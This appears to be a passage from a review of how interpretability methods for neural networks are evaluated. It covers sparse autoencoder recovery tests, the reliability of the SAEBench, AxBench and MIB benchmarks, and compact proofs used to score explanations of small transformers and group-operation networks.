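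Researchers can also build artificial activations instead of whole networks. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known features, each activation a list of 100 numbers with about 20 features active, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, the autoencoders each explained 71% of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others recovered almost none.

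TopK's success in the simpler setting shows that the data contained enough information to find the right answer, so something about the other three made them fail. Heap and colleagues' autoencoders came close to perfect recovery on an easier problem, with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five active at once. An autoencoder can therefore get a high reconstruction score whether it finds nearly all the features or hardly any.

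### What the benchmarks can tell apart

Three benchmarks from 2025 let researchers compare methods on the same tasks. MIB, whose circuit scores were explained in the previous section, also tests whether methods can find where a model stores a variable. Methods that learn from labelled examples did best on this test, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the original neurons. SAEBench collects measures for comparing sparse autoencoders. AxBench tests whether methods can detect a concept in a model's activations and steer the model towards it.

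On AxBench, asking for the concept in the prompt steered models better than adjusting autoencoder features did. Chanin (2026) notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that a simple direction also beat the features. This direction is the model's average activations on texts with the concept minus its average on texts without it. A later reply argues that autoencoders can beat such simple baselines.

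The steering result matters to an engineer who wants to control a model. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone understands the model, because prompting requires no knowledge of its internals. Researchers could describe a feature correctly even if adjusting it is a clumsy way to change the output.

Chanin also examined SAEBench itself. Researchers use it to choose between slightly different autoencoders, so its scores need to be stable enough to detect small improvements. He ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random choices made during the test, and calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable:

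| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept from one feature, newer version | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature, older version | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Removing a bias (SCR), 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Disrupting one concept only (TPP), 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

By this standard, two autoencoders that scored 0.09 and 0.17 on the last test would be indistinguishable. The figures also apply to the comparison with random parts, because Korznikov and colleagues used the older detection test on the same layer of the same model. They found a difference of 0.03 between ordinary and restricted autoencoders, which is smaller than the 0.035 needed to distinguish a single pair of scores.

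A perfectly repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin therefore trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations with 16,384 known features and compared each autoencoder's scores with how well it had recovered those features. The tests for detecting concepts did fairly well. Their rank correlation with recovery reached 0.82 (1 would mean exactly the same order) on tasks that included both features the autoencoders could be expected to find and features they could not.

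SCR did much worse. It starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained to recognise doctors from examples in which every doctor was male. It then measures how much of the bias goes away when researchers switch off the features most associated with gender. Chanin built an autoencoder that contained exactly the right features, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test switched off 500 features, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores. On a real language model, SCR and TPP scores at this setting fell as training went on. He recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

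The newer detection test, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, was the most reliable, but it still had difficulty distinguishing similar autoencoders. When Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, several tests ranked a different variant first each time. A published ranking of such variants could easily reflect the random numbers used to start training.

Some researchers reasonably worry that fixed benchmarks encourage people to refine existing methods when a young field should still be exploring. But the alternative, judging methods by striking examples, favours well-known laboratories and makes it harder to notice when a simple method works as well. Researchers could check SAEBench only because its scores were public and repeatable, and it would be a worse guide without that checking.

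### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

A label score depends on a language model's judgement. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposes a measure based on mathematical proof instead. If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove that it is usually right without running it on every input. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof and guarantee an accuracy closer to the network's real one.

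Researchers tested the idea on 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They found that the attention layer attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, so a 12 gets about 12 times as much attention as a 10. The layer copies the numbers it attends to into the output, so the model usually outputs the largest.

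The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and counts the right answers, without using this explanation. Other proofs use the explanation to skip most of this work, but they must assume the worst case for the parts of the network it leaves out. Suppose the explained part gives the right answer a lead of 3 over its nearest rival. If the unexplained part can change that lead by at most 2, the network is certain to be right. If it could change the lead by 4, the proof must count the input as a failure, even if the network gets it right.

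| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the network's paths and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation throughout | 2 million | 70.2% |

This is a version of Søgaard's trade-off between an explanation's size and its accuracy, with the work needed for the proof replacing size. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise presents compact proofs as a way to assess accuracy and simplicity together. Gross and colleagues also found that proofs which treated attention as depending only on the size of each number gave tighter guarantees for networks where this was closer to true, so a more faithful explanation gave a better guarantee for the same amount of work.

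The method can't guarantee high accuracy for a null model such as a network with random weights, because that network would find the largest number only occasionally and a valid proof can't guarantee more accuracy than the network has. A false explanation can't raise the guarantee either, because the program that checks the proof doesn't assume the explanation is true.

The main difficulty is that worst-case bounds become very pessimistic when many small errors are combined. If 100 independent errors each add or subtract 1, their total is typically about 10, but the worst case is 100. When Gross and colleagues approximated several tables of weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to build up. A loose guarantee may therefore come from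 a correct explanation of a noisy network. The problem is likely to be worse in networks with dozens of layers.

### Rival explanations of networks that combine shuffles

Proofs have also helped with a disagreement about small networks that researchers trained to combine two elements of a group. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113, and so do the ways of shuffling a set of cards. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways. Given two of these shuffles, the network has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing the first and then the second.

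*A Toy Model of Universality* explained these networks through representation theory, which represents each shuffle as a table of numbers, so that combining two shuffles means multiplying their tables. Four lines of evidence supported this account. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) studied the same task and proposed that the networks use cosets, which are sets of shuffles that share a certain effect. For example, if one shuffle moves the card in position 1 to position 3, and the next moves the card in position 3 to position 5, the combined shuffle moves the card in position 1 to position 5. Only 24 of the 120 shuffles do this, and a few more facts of this kind leave one answer.

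*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reports structure in the weights that both accounts had missed. With four cards, each card can be pictured as a corner of a tetrahedron (a pyramid with four triangular faces), and each shuffle as a rotation or reflection that moves the corners onto each other. A table of numbers describes the whole movement, and a coset contains the movements that take one particular corner to the same place. In networks trained on four cards, Wu and colleagues found the tetrahedron itself in the weights. For five cards, the equivalent is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

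They then turned their explanation into a proof. It ran three times faster than checking every pair of shuffles and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained on five cards. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

This is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete, and the kind that supporters of both earlier accounts could accept. It does not prove those accounts false. Wu and colleagues might have missed a cleverer proof based on one of them, and the tetrahedron suggests that each described part of the mechanism. More than half of the networks also fell short of the 95% guarantee. Some of them may work differently, or their weights may be noisier.

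*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* had itself warned researchers to treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly. Both earlier accounts had looked convincing on ordinary evidence, and they described networks with a single hidden layer, trained on a task that mathematicians fully understand.

### What each view implies for metrics

If the learned computation is opaque in principle, there is no correct explanation to compare others against. A label score would then measure only how easily a language model can describe a feature, and a faithfulness score only how well one system imitates another. Such scores might still be useful, but they would not measure understanding. The random transformers seem to support this view, since their average label score can be high even though they have learned nothing to describe.

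But the null models discredit only a particular set of scores. Several better measures do detect the difference between trained and random networks, which one would not expect if there were no learned computation to find. The proofs are also hard to reconcile with the view that networks are opaque in principle, at least for small networks, because a wrong explanation could not have produced them. Someone who thinks that only large models are opaque can accept all of this, since nobody has a compact proof for a large language model.

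If the computation is open to inspection but too large to grasp, every readable explanation leaves something out, and the right measure is a curve showing how much more accurate an explanation becomes as it gets longer. The transformers that find the largest number have such a curve, even though they are tiny and researchers understand them fairly well. Much of the lost accuracy in their case comes from noise that nobody can summarise, so size is not the only reason to measure explanations this way.

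If the computation is recoverable, the share of a network's behaviour that an explanation covers is meaningful only if researchers have validated how they calculate it. They would need to show that the method recovers known circuits, gives random circuits low scores, and produces stable results when they repeat the test. Results for small networks, such as those that combine permutations, come close to this standard, but no percentage published for a large language model does.

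The evidence therefore favours the trade-off curve for large models at present, but it does not show that they are too large to understand. The curve is much more informative if researchers also draw one for a null model. Suppose a circuit of 50 components reproduces 80% of a model's performance on some task. If randomly chosen circuits of the same size average 10%, the researchers have probably found something specific to the task, but if they average 75%, the choice of components does not explain most of the 80%.
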